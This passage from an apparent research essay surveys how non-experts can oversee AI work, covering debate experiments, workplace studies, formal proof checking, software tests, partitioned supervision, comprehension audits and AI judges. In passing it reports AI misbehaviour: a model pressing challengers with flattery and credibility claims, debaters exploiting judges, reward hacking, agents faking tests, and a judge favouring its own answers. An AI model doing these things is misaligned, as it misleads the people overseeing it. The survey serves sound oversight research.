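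People who accepted the scientific consensus were still easy to mislead. When people with mainstream views started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 39.5% kept their answer. Someone can believe that masks work without knowing whether a cloth mask filters less well than a surgical one. Similarly, a manager can know that courts usually enforce liability caps without knowing whether this cap is enforceable.

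Judges were also better calibrated after debate than after consultancy. Their Brier score (lower is better) was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, so judges who had watched a debate did only slightly better than that, and those who had questioned a consultant did worse.

### When the single AI chooses its own answer

Both experiments assigned the consultant its answer, so a judge who always believed it would be right about half the time. When a manager asks an AI for advice, it normally argues for the answer it rates most likely to be correct. Elasky and colleagues note that assigning the answer can make consultancy look weaker than it is, because the AI may have to defend an answer it would not otherwise give.

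The figures from Rahman and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how judges would do with an open consultant. The consultant argued for the wrong answer in 230 sessions, and the judges ended up rejecting it in 86 of them, a catch rate of 37%. It argued for the right answer in 218 sessions, and the judges rejected it in 35, a false-alarm rate of 16%. If they treated an open consultant the same way, their accuracy would be:

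0.84*p* + 0.37(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is how often the AI is right when it chooses for itself. The score for debate is about 70% and is assumed not to depend on *p*, because one of the two debaters always defends the right answer.

| How often the AI is right | Accept its answer unread | Question the AI, then decide | Watch a debate, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
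| 90% | 90% | 79% | 70% |

Debate is the best of the three when the AI is right less than about 70% of the time, and the worst when it is right more often. Current AIs are well above that level on questions like those in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. Five commercial models that the researchers chose as weaker judges were right about 85% to 93% of the time before they read any debate. A participant who simply accepted the answers of one of these models would have beaten the best jury by about 20 percentage points.

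Supporters of debate could reply that it is meant for AIs whose answers nobody can safely accept, perhaps because the AIs are trying to mislead people or because nobody can measure how often they are right. In such a case, 70% may be much better than the alternative. But this argument doesn't apply to a manager whose AI is usually right and occasionally makes an honest mistake.

The manager could still use a debate to decide what to send to a lawyer. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time on two-option questions, the manager is right 70% of the time after a debate, and their errors are independent. If the manager sends the lawyer every case where the manager and the AI disagree, the lawyer reads 34% of the answers and sees 70% of the AI's errors. In practice, the lawyer would probably see a smaller share of the errors, because an argument that misleads the AI may mislead the manager too.

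A debate also gives both AIs a chance to win by style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. Rhetorical style shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. People who reported relevant expertise were no less affected.

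### When a weaker AI is the judge

Training an AI through debate takes far more verdicts than people could supply, so researchers often use a weaker AI as the judge. Elasky and colleagues had a strong model solve a programming problem or a logic puzzle and defend its solution. A second AI, the critic, then said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the first AI defended its solution without a critic.

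The researchers tried five pairings of a stronger and a weaker model. In three, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Judges accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected almost no more of the right ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious.

In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. These critics were hardly better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. The judges also checked less when there was a critic, and tended to summarise its objection as if it were testimony.

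Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, and a single critique provided most of the benefit. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found something similar with an AI judge. On hard questions, the judge was right 56.7% of the time after hearing one consultant, 62.0% after hearing a separate consultant for each answer, and 65.7% after a debate. More than half of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from hearing both sides, without either responding to the other. This fits Recchia and colleagues' finding that people caught more of an AI's errors after reading a prepared argument for each answer.

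Debate may also make AIs more honest during training. Carro and colleagues credit Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2026) with the first evidence that training through debate reduces reward hacking compared with standard training on another AI's ratings. Reward hacking is when an AI earns high ratings without doing the task well. In another recent project, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

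If such training works, lay people could get fewer misleading answers from the AIs they use without having to judge a debate themselves. But we can't infer from these experiments how well lay people judge, because an AI judge may have already learned the answer in training and can work through a long program without getting tired.

Experiments that tested both human and AI judges found different results for each. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people improved after a debate, but most of the AI judges did not. GPT-5.2's score rose from 85% to 90%, while the score of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. In the COVID-19 experiment, AI judges that imitated the participants' backgrounds and beliefs scored 78.5% after a debate, while the participants scored 70.1%. A method that works with AI judges may therefore fail with people, and vice versa.

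According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked what it said. This suggests looking for the same two conditions when the judge is a person. A capable AI will usually be better than a lay judge at spotting errors, but the second condition is harder to meet. The manager can read the clause to confirm a critic's claim that it contains no exception for deliberate wrongdoing. But if the critic claims that courts require such an exception, the manager has to find a reliable source or take the critic's word for it.

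## What happens when workers use AI outside their own field

At work, the person who asks an AI for a draft usually checks it, edits it and sends it on. Some firms hope this will let staff do work that used to need a specialist from another department, and researchers have tested the idea with employees doing realistic tasks.

### Articles for investors

*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at IG Group, a British online trading company that publishes articles about investing. The 78 participants came from three groups of employees (Rand, 2026, *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*). Twelve were web analysts, who write these articles as part of their job. Twenty-six were marketing specialists, who do related work but don't write articles. Forty were technology specialists, such as software developers and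 data scientists.

Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants planned an article, choosing its structure, keywords and main points, and then wrote it. The researchers randomly gave some participants an AI tool built for the company. IG executives rated the results from 1 to 5.

| | Planning without AI | Planning with AI | Writing with AI |
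|---|---|---|---|
| Writers (web analysts) | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketers | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technologists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

In planning, the technologists trailed the writers by 0.80 points without AI and by 0.07 points with it. All three groups planned better with AI than the writers did without it.

AI made almost no difference to the technologists' writing scores, which averaged 3.42 without it and 3.38 with it. Rand gives 3.42 as the score with AI, so one account may have swapped the two figures. The marketers' articles were nearly as good as the writers' when both had AI. Harvard Business Review gives no score for the marketers' unaided writing, so it is unclear how much of this was due to AI.

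AI did save time. Across the groups, planning took about 23 minutes with AI and 63 without it, and writing took 22 minutes with AI and 87 without it.

Vendraminelli and colleagues call the point where AI stops narrowing the gap the "GenAI wall". Iavor Bojinov, one of the researchers, and François Candelon write in their 2026 column *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* that the technologists edited the AI's text as if it were technical documentation. They cut marketing language, removed lines inviting readers to take action, and made articles too short to rank well in search engines. One data scientist didn't understand the AI's suggested opening lines and "added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" According to Harvard Business Review, many other technologists pasted in what the AI wrote.

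Someone who pastes in everything the AI writes has a catch rate of zero, and cutting good passages counts as a false alarm. The technologists who made cuts did so because they preferred clear, direct prose, not because they were careless. That preference is a good standard for a software manual, but they applied it to writing with other aims. Psychologists call it negative transfer when something learned in one setting makes a person do worse in another.

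### From doing a task to checking it

People who write with AI have to decide which parts of its draft to keep, and so do reviewers. Bojinov told the workplace publication Charter that people who know little about an area are just "performing at the baseline of the model". They may catch blatant errors, but they generally can't improve on what the AI gives them.

If that is right, the planning scores are weak evidence about the technologists' judgment. Suppose the AI's plans deserve about 4.1. Then anyone who keeps one will score about 4.1, whether or not they could have told it from a bad plan. All three groups scored between 4.05 and 4.18, as we would expect if most people kept the AI's plan. Edward McFowland, another of the researchers, offers Rand a different explanation: planning needs a structured way of thinking that technologists are used to. But the technologists' unaided plans scored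 no better than the marketers', so this habit can't have helped them much by itself.

The writing scores are also imperfect evidence about oversight, because they combine the ability to notice a problem with the ability to fix it. A technologist may have sensed that a paragraph was weak without knowing how to improve it. In a firm with a good procedure, that person could have sent the paragraph to a writer, but the experiment scored only the finished article. Without a score for the AI's unedited articles, we also can't tell whether the technologists' changes made the articles better or worse overall.

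The experiment also didn't measure how often workers caught the AI's mistakes. The graders assessed clarity and writing competence, so an article with a false statement about how a financial product works might still have scored well. The groups were also small. The 12 writers were split between working with and without AI, so each of their averages comes from only a few people.

The marketers may be the more useful group for thinking about oversight. Olga Pirog, who used to run AI at IG, told Harvard Business Review that they "knew what good content looked like" but had no experience of producing it. An overseer needs to recognize good work more than to have experience producing it. Similarly, someone who negotiates contracts every week would know less law than a lawyer but much more than the sales manager, and might be able to check the manager's liability clause after seeing many such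 clauses and hearing lawyers argue about them.

### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

A larger experiment gave more encouraging results. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) studied staff at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble who spent a day developing a new idea for their own part of the business. The published version covers 791 people. Participants worked alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert evaluators scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

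| | Everyone | Product development is a core part of the job | It is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair without AI | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

*Gain in quality over one person working without AI, in standard deviations.*

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations would put the average person with AI above about 64% of those working alone without it. People from research and development tended to propose technical ideas when working without AI, while commercial staff proposed marketing ideas, but with AI the two groups' proposals were about equally technical.

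Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that AI can replace some of the expertise that less experienced staff would otherwise get from a colleague. Their figures support this less than the table suggests, because among people working alone without AI, those whose core job was product development scored only 0.02 standard deviations higher than the others. AI raised both groups' scores, but there was hardly any gap for it to close.

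The participants were also working fairly close to their own field. They worked on products from their own business unit and averaged more than ten years at the company, so they had more in common with IG's marketers than with its technologists.

The experiment also tested judgment more directly. Everyone came up with five ideas and picked one to develop, and the researchers checked whether it was the one the evaluators had rated highest. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI and about 20% for random choice. AI users still ended up with better ideas because all five of theirs tended to be better.

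AI improved the proposals, but people became worse at telling which ones were best. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI may have flattered people about their first ideas, or that people understand an idea less well when they didn't fully work it out themselves. In many proposals, more than three-quarters of the sentences came almost word for word from the AI. A firm that looked only at the quality of the proposals would miss the decline in people's judgment.

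People with AI were also 9 percentage points less likely than people working alone without it to expect their proposal to rank in the top 10%, although their proposals were better on average. Underconfidence is a safer mistake for an overseer than overconfidence, because people who doubt their work are more likely to ask for help.

### When the AI argues back

Some workers challenge what an AI tells them. Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, and in many of them the employees tried to check the model's reasoning by asking for clarification or pointing out a problem. Walsh describes the results in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*.

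GPT-4 usually defended its recommendation, and did so more intensely the more the consultants challenged it. It first produced more statistics to support its answer. If a consultant persisted, its replies contained apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the same conclusion. Its next replies combined all of these with claims about its own credibility. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* warns that so much unrequested data could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgment.

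Stephen Downes, who writes about technology in education, fairly objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the business problem may not have had a correct answer. If no brand was clearly best, GPT-4 may not have been wrong to keep the same recommendation. Walsh also describes how the model responded, not how often the consultants gave in, so we don't know how many of them it misled.

Newer models may withdraw their answers more readily when challenged, but this wouldn't necessarily help. An AI's reaction to a challenge is informative only if it differs between right and wrong answers. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and when challenged it withdraws 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. In 100 answers, it will withdraw six wrong ones and eight right ones, so an answer it withdraws is still more likely right than wrong. When it keeps an answer, the chance that the answer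 is right rises only from 80% to about 84%.

The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat. The consultants had business training and could presumably have tested some of the model's figures themselves. A sales manager who asks an AI whether a liability clause is enforceable, and gets three paragraphs of case law, has no similar way to judge whether the reply answers the question or only adds more text.

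### How people review AI work in practice

Even people who know the subject may not oversee an AI the way their firm intends. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 12 students and researchers in psychology and computer science, all of whom had graded university tests before. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer.

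Most of them started grading the answers themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found that they couldn't finish and that the AI wasn't saving them any work. Some felt frustrated or useless. One said the format of the answers had brought back old grading habits.

After a discussion, the participants thought of better ways to use the time. They could check answers with no marks or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worst, or look at students who had narrowly failed. One participant had already been looking only for marks that were too low, reasoning that a mark that was too high wouldn't hurt the student. Someone who knows no psychology could list the students who narrowly failed, but deciding whether one of them deserved another mark requires knowing the subject.

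Redoing the work is slow, but it gives the reviewer their own opinion to compare with the AI's. The sales manager couldn't form one about a liability clause.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who regularly use AI agents, programs that plan and carry out coding tasks largely by themselves. Most were highly experienced, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched the agent work. They did much of their oversight before it wrote any code, by giving it standing instructions, working out a plan with it, and breaking large jobs into pieces small enough to test.

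When the code was finished, some developers read every line, especially if it was going into a larger system that colleagues depended on. Many took shortcuts, such as checking the agent's plan and assuming it had been followed, relying on the code passing its tests, or skimming the results for anything odd. These shortcuts still use a developer's knowledge, because someone has to recognise a sensible plan and decide what the tests should cover.

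In unfamiliar areas, the developers often trusted the agent. One described using a software library for the first time and having to rely on the AI's explanation of how it worked. Another had released a feature written in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". The feature worked, and an experienced programmer can probably spot some mistakes in any language. But code can look right to someone who knows other languages and still break a rule specific to Go.

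Neither study measured how many errors people missed, and the interviews depend on what developers chose to say about their habits. Still, the interviews suggest that experts check AI work less when they leave their field, when an employer would want them to check more. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect other groups of workers to find oversight harder than these developers did.

### Managers who supervise specialists

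Supporters of non-expert oversight have a good practical argument, which is that managers have always supervised people who know more than they do. A chief executive who can't program may run a software firm, and a hospital director may never have treated a patient. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the programmer's new role as "developer-manager". If someone can manage a lawyer without knowing the law, perhaps they can manage an AI that drafts contracts.

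Research on leadership suggests that knowing the work helps leaders manage it. In *Physician-Leaders and Hospital Performance* (2011), the management researcher Amanda Goodall studied highly ranked American hospitals in three fields of medicine. Those run by doctors had quality scores about 25% higher than the rest. In *Highly Cited Leaders and the Performance of Research Universities* (2009), Goodall followed 55 universities and found that those led by more accomplished scholars tended to do better in research some years later.

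These findings are correlations, and the best hospitals may find it easier to recruit doctors as leaders. The university study reduces this problem by looking at later performance. Many of the highly ranked hospitals had directors who were not doctors, so medical training is evidently not essential to running a good hospital.

Benjamin Artz, Goodall and Andrew Oswald studied ordinary supervisors in *Boss Competence and Worker Well-Being* (2017), using data on about 35,000 workers in the United States and Britain. Workers were more satisfied with their jobs if their boss was competent, which the researchers measured partly by asking whether the boss could do the worker's job. However, satisfied workers may rate their bosses generously. The study also measured job satisfaction, which is different from catching mistakes and which firms wouldn't normally worry about when supervising an AI.

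None of this research measured how often bosses catch errors in specialists' work, and generalists at the top of an organisation seldom try to. A hospital director doesn't review diagnoses. Senior doctors check junior doctors' work and tell the director about problems, so the director can rely on their medical knowledge. The success of generalist managers is therefore evidence for a system that includes experts, but it is weak evidence about how a manager would do working alone with an AI.

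### What a manager relies on

A sales manager who deals directly with a lawyer has several reasons to trust the lawyer's drafts, even though the manager can't judge them.

A manager can judge a lawyer by their track record, which Goldman thought might be a novice's best evidence. An AI can have a track record too, but success at one task is weaker evidence that it will do well at the next. Candelon and Bojinov describe AI as having a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that it can do one task well and fail at another that seems no harder. IG, for example, could have seen how well its technologists planned articles with AI and expected the finished articles to be just as good. People's abilities are uneven too, but a manager usually has a rough idea of what a competent contract lawyer can do.

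A manager can also rely on a lawyer's liability. A lawyer who gives negligent advice may have to pay for the damage and could lose the right to practise, so they have a reason to check the draft and turn down work they aren't qualified to do. An AI faces no comparable penalty, and the company that sells it probably limits its liability by contract. One participant in the workshops by Faas and colleagues said that somebody should be responsible for a grade, and "we can't say it is the AI". In practice, the responsibility may pass to whoever approved the draft.

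Liability also changes how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose a lawyer and an AI both get 95% of clauses right, and a missed error costs the firm ten times as much as a false alarm. By the rule for unequal costs, a reviewer who overturns clauses needs a catch rate at least 1.9 times their false-alarm rate. If the firm can recover 80% of its losses from the lawyer's insurer, a missed error costs it only twice as much as a false alarm, and the required ratio for the lawyer's drafts rises to 9.5. A manager with a ratio of 4 should leave the lawyer's drafts alone but check the AI's. Real claims are slow and uncertain, so the difference would be smaller. Still, a manager who has learned over the years to sign lawyers' drafts unchecked could be wrong to do the same with an AI's, even if the AI is just as accurate.

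AI compares best with human professionals as a source of second opinions. A second lawyer may charge hundreds of dollars to read a contract, while a second AI costs almost nothing. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers were similar. That confidence is reasonable to the extent that the two agents make different mistakes. Two lawyers can also share a misconception, but each has a reputation to protect and a reason to point out the other's error.

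Managers also depend on specialists to raise problems without being asked. The manager didn't know to ask whether the cap covered deliberate wrongdoing, but a good lawyer would have brought it up. An AI often does this too, but when it doesn't, the manager may not be able to tell from its tone. One developer estimated that an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time and added, "It is very confident, so you don't get to know."

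A firm can keep most of these protections by having its lawyer use the AI and the sales manager supervise the lawyer. The lawyer would still be liable for the draft and tell the manager about a bad clause. If the firm dismisses the lawyer and gives the AI to the manager, it keeps the second opinions and part of the track record, but nobody who knows the law is responsible for what the contract says.

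## Checks that need less subject knowledge

A firm that has dismissed its lawyer might look for a way to check an AI's work without anyone having to understand it. Mathematicians have such a check and have already used it to confirm a proof too long for anyone to read.

### Proofs that a computer checks

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long, and reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take 590 days. The day after its release, following several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct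 in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

This was possible because the proof is in Lean, a language in which each step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the whole proof if any step fails, no matter how long the proof is, how persuasive it sounds, or whether a person or an AI wrote it. Anyone who trusts the kernel and Lean's basic axioms can therefore accept the result without reading the proof. Other people can repeat the check on their own computers. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein did so in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and also confirmed a 76,000-line version that appeared five days after the first.

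But the kernel establishes only that the proof proves the formal statement it comes with. A person still has to confirm that this statement correctly states the Riemann hypothesis. The zeta function takes complex numbers as inputs and equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other input where it equals zero has a real part of ½. Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, states this in a few lines that rely on its definition of the zeta function. To check those lines, a person needs to know some complex analysis and some Lean, but far less than they would need to follow the proof.

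Errors in a formal statement do the most harm when they make it easier to prove. If someone forgot to exclude −2, −4 and −6, the statement would be false, and Lean would reject any attempted proof. If someone added a condition that no number can meet, the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

*FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts mistranslations like these into 28 kinds. Some come from Lean's arithmetic. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it replaces any negative result with zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that *n* − 5 is at least zero for every natural number *n*, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. Such errors are easy to overlook because the code still compiles, meaning Lean accepts the statement as well formed.

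To study these errors, Wang and colleagues had an AI plant them in correct statements. The AI produced about 70,000 faulty versions, and roughly four in five still compiled. Compiling is therefore weak evidence of a good translation, though these figures don't measure how often AIs mistranslate by accident.

A non-expert might ask an AI to translate the formal statement back into English and compare the result with the original. Wang and colleagues warn that the second translation can hide an error in the first. For example, if the AI mistakenly translates "*n* − 5" as ordinary subtraction, the English will look right. They also trained a model to detect mistranslations directly. It scored 0.88 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of errors a detector finds with the share of its warnings that are right, and it located the faulty part of a statement 75% of the time. This helps, but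 someone still has to deal with the errors it misses.

Experts also miss some mistranslations. Earlier studies found mistranslated statements in MiniF2F and ProofNet, two widely used collections. The Riemann hypothesis is a safer case because it is famous and many mathematicians can examine the same few lines of its formal statement. If an AI has just written both a new theorem and its formal statement, perhaps nobody has examined either.

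Machine-checked proof also works only for claims that people can state exactly. The sales manager can't use it to find out whether a court would enforce a liability clause, because nobody has written down in formal terms what judges will accept.

### Tests that a program has to pass

Suppose the manager asks an AI for a program that calculates customer discounts. The manager can't read the code, but knows that 100 licences at $10 each with a 5% discount should cost $950. A software test gives the program an input like this and compares its output with the expected answer. The manager doesn't need to know how to program to write the test, only the firm's prices, which are the manager's area of expertise.

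A test reveals nothing about inputs that nobody tried. If a program gets a share *r* of orders wrong, the chance that it passes *n* tests on randomly chosen orders is:

(1 − *r*)^*n*

A program that gets one order in 1,000 wrong will pass 100 such tests about 90% of the time. The manager would need about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of finding the fault, and would have to know the right price for each one. Experienced testers need far fewer, because they try the cases where programs tend to break. The manager would probably think to test a refund, but perhaps not two customers buying the last licence at the same moment.

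Code can also pass its tests and still be unacceptable. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written changes to their projects. METR reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed a standard benchmark's tests. The AIs dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would. Maintainers may also reject working code because it is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions, so not every rejection means that the tests missed a bug. But a firm that has to maintain the program for years will care about those problems too, and the manager can't write tests for most of them.

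Tests are weaker evidence when the AI can tailor its work to pass them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) lists incomplete programs and faked tests among the known misbehaviour of AI agents. A firm can reduce this risk by keeping some tests where the AI can't see or edit them. Somebody has to know enough to set that up, and to notice if the AI has written a program that recognises the test orders and returns the expected prices.

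### Specialists who rule out answers

Some questions are too broad for any one expert. A patient's symptoms may come from the heart, lungs, stomach or muscles, and a cardiologist may only be able to rule out the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI's accuracy from such partial answers.

Their method needs questions with *K* possible answers and one specialist for each answer. For every question, a randomly chosen specialist says whether the answer lies in their field. A yes settles the question, while a no rules out only one option.

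An AI that has the right answer will never have chosen the ruled-out option, as long as the specialist is correct. An AI that is wrong has chosen one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of them. So a wrong answer matches the ruled-out option once in every *K* − 1 cases, and multiplying the number of matches by *K* − 1 gives an estimate of the number of errors. Yin and colleagues write this as:

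estimated accuracy = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

Here *q* is the share of ruled-out options that the AI avoided.

Suppose an AI diagnoses 400 patients, each with one of the four causes above. On average, the specialists will say yes for 100 patients and no for 300. If the AI chose the ruled-out cause for 30 of those 300, *q* is 0.9. The estimated accuracy is then 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%, and nobody had to know the full diagnosis of any of the 300 to calculate it.

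The estimate is less precise than one based on complete answers. With 300 patients, its standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 60% to 80%. To match the precision of complete answers, a firm would need 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many partial ones, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the AI's accuracy. That is about four times as many in this example, and 71 times as many with 16 options and an AI that is right 20% of the time.

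Yin and colleagues tested the method on several sets of questions. On one set of medical exam questions, 300 partial answers per run gave an average estimate of 92.7%, the same as the figure from the full answer key. They also used partial answers to improve AI systems automatically, and these systems did better than ones people had designed by hand.

However, the researchers generated the specialists' replies from the answer keys instead of asking real specialists, so the replies were always right. Real specialists make mistakes, and the method magnifies those mistakes. If specialists wrongly ruled out one in ten of the cases that belonged to their own field, an AI with a true accuracy of 70% would appear to be right about 64% of the time.

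Because the specialist is chosen at random, the same set of replies can score any number of AIs. But random choice is wasteful for checking one AI's answers, and in the example it would expose only about half of the AI's roughly 120 errors. If the AI says that the heart is the cause, the hospital should ask the cardiologist. A cardiologist who can reliably recognise when the heart isn't the cause will catch every case in which the AI wrongly names the heart.

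Partitioned supervision lets each expert know less, but it doesn't reduce the number of experts a firm needs, and someone still has to draw up a list of options that includes the right one. Yin and colleagues suggest using it to find faults in software, with each engineer saying whether a bug could have come from their own component. It suits contracts less well. A data protection lawyer could rule out problems with personal data and a tax lawyer could rule out problems with tax, but a contract can have several faults at once, and one may be in a field where nobody thought to consult an expert.

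### Asking people to explain the work

Experts can lose track of work in their own field if an AI produces it faster than they can read it. Bodkin and colleagues argue that this is already happening in AI research, and that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before it becomes too hard for experts to understand. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

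Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. A person still approves the results, but Bodkin and colleagues note that the definition of "leads" doesn't require that person to understand them.

One proposed check is a comprehension audit, which tests the people responsible for the work rather than the work itself. An independent auditor chooses and studies a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, then meets the people responsible for it. They have to explain it without help from an AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. For each important aspect, the team needs at least one person who understands it, but no one has to understand everything.

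The team needs a thorough understanding of the design, how the code behaves and the process that produced it. Good familiarity is enough for the findings and the analysis of results. Nobody has to explain why the model behaves as it does internally, because the field can't do that yet.

If the team fails, it has to stop developing that work, and the company can't release anything that depends on it until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw what it released.

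Auditors would examine only a sample. If a team doesn't understand a fifth of its work, auditing ten randomly chosen pieces has an 89% chance of finding at least one failure. If the team doesn't understand one piece in a hundred, the chance is about 10%. So audits could reveal that a team has stopped paying attention, but would probably miss an isolated lapse.

Bodkin and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that audits would help. They cite an experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. They also analyzed leading open-source AI projects and found that the amount of code rose while human review comments per line fell. This fits their account, though the code could also have needed fewer comments. Nobody has yet shown that teams that pass an audit catch more of an AI's errors.

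An audit also needs an auditor who knows the subject. Suppose a firm audited the sales manager on the liability clause. The manager could correctly explain that the clause limits what the firm owes to twelve months of fees. An auditor without legal training would probably pass the manager, but a lawyer would ask what happens if the firm causes the damage on purpose. The manager would have no answer, and the firm would learn before signing that nobody responsible for the contract understood it.

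### AI reviewers in place of the expert

A firm that is short of expert time could ask a second AI to act as the expert. Researchers and companies already do this on a large scale when they test AI systems, because people are slow and expensive. They give a model an answer, often with a marking rubric, and ask it for a score. Whether a non-expert can rely on that score depends on how closely it matches the one experts would have given.

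In a Polish experiment on law, GPT-4o's marks matched those of the official examiners very poorly. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three AIs sit the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. Part of the exam was to write a judgment in a made-up case. The official examining committee marked the AIs' judgments, and so did GPT-4o, which was given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

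| Who wrote the judgment | Examining committee | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik (a Polish model) | 8 | 85 |

*Marks out of 100. The pass mark was 50.*

GPT-4o would have passed all three judgments, but the committee failed them all. They disagreed most about the legal provisions the judgments relied on, for which the committee gave each judgment 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave each 28. One judgment cited an article that doesn't exist. Another, according to the committee, raised a problem that wasn't in the case.

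The committee and GPT-4o agreed most closely on style and language. Even the committee at first thought the judgments were legally sound, and changed its mind only on closer reading. GPT-4o seems to have relied on that first impression, though it had the correct analysis for comparison. In this case, giving the AI judge the experts' knowledge in writing was not enough. But the experiment involved only three documents and one AI judge, a 2024 model.

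*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison with newer models. OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, and three general models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) answered 620 questions that American doctors had put to OpenEvidence. Then 149 doctors judged pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, without being told which system had written them. The three general models judged the same pairs.

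Doctors and AI judges generally agreed that OpenEvidence was best, but they ranked the other systems differently. The researchers used Kendall's tau to measure how similar the rankings were. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| AI judge | Average tau with the doctors' ranking | Pairs of systems ranked the same way |
|---|---|---|
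| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 40% |
| All three combined | −0.067 | 47% |

*The last column follows from tau. Unrelated rankings would agree on 50% of pairs.*

GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, which the doctors had rated the worst. The three judges combined did worse than Gemini or Claude alone. Voting helps when judges make different mistakes, as with juries of lay people, but these judges evidently did not differ in a helpful way.

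The doctors' verdicts are an imperfect standard. Two doctors who judged the same pair agreed about 75% of the time, and they typically spent about two minutes on each comparison. Every system also scored better on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two, and GPT-5.5 usually gave the shorter answer. The doctors may therefore have marked it down partly for brevity, just as lay people in other experiments put more trust in long explanations. OpenEvidence, which came first, had an interest in the result, supplied most of the questions and sent out the surveys. This is a reason for caution about its ranking, but it matters less for the comparison between doctors and AI judges, who saw the same answers.

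Unlike those two experiments, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AIs to judge proposals for AI safety research, whose value nobody knows yet. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored proposals that an AI had written, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues used these scores to choose 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher thought one was clearly better, and asked AIs which one it was.

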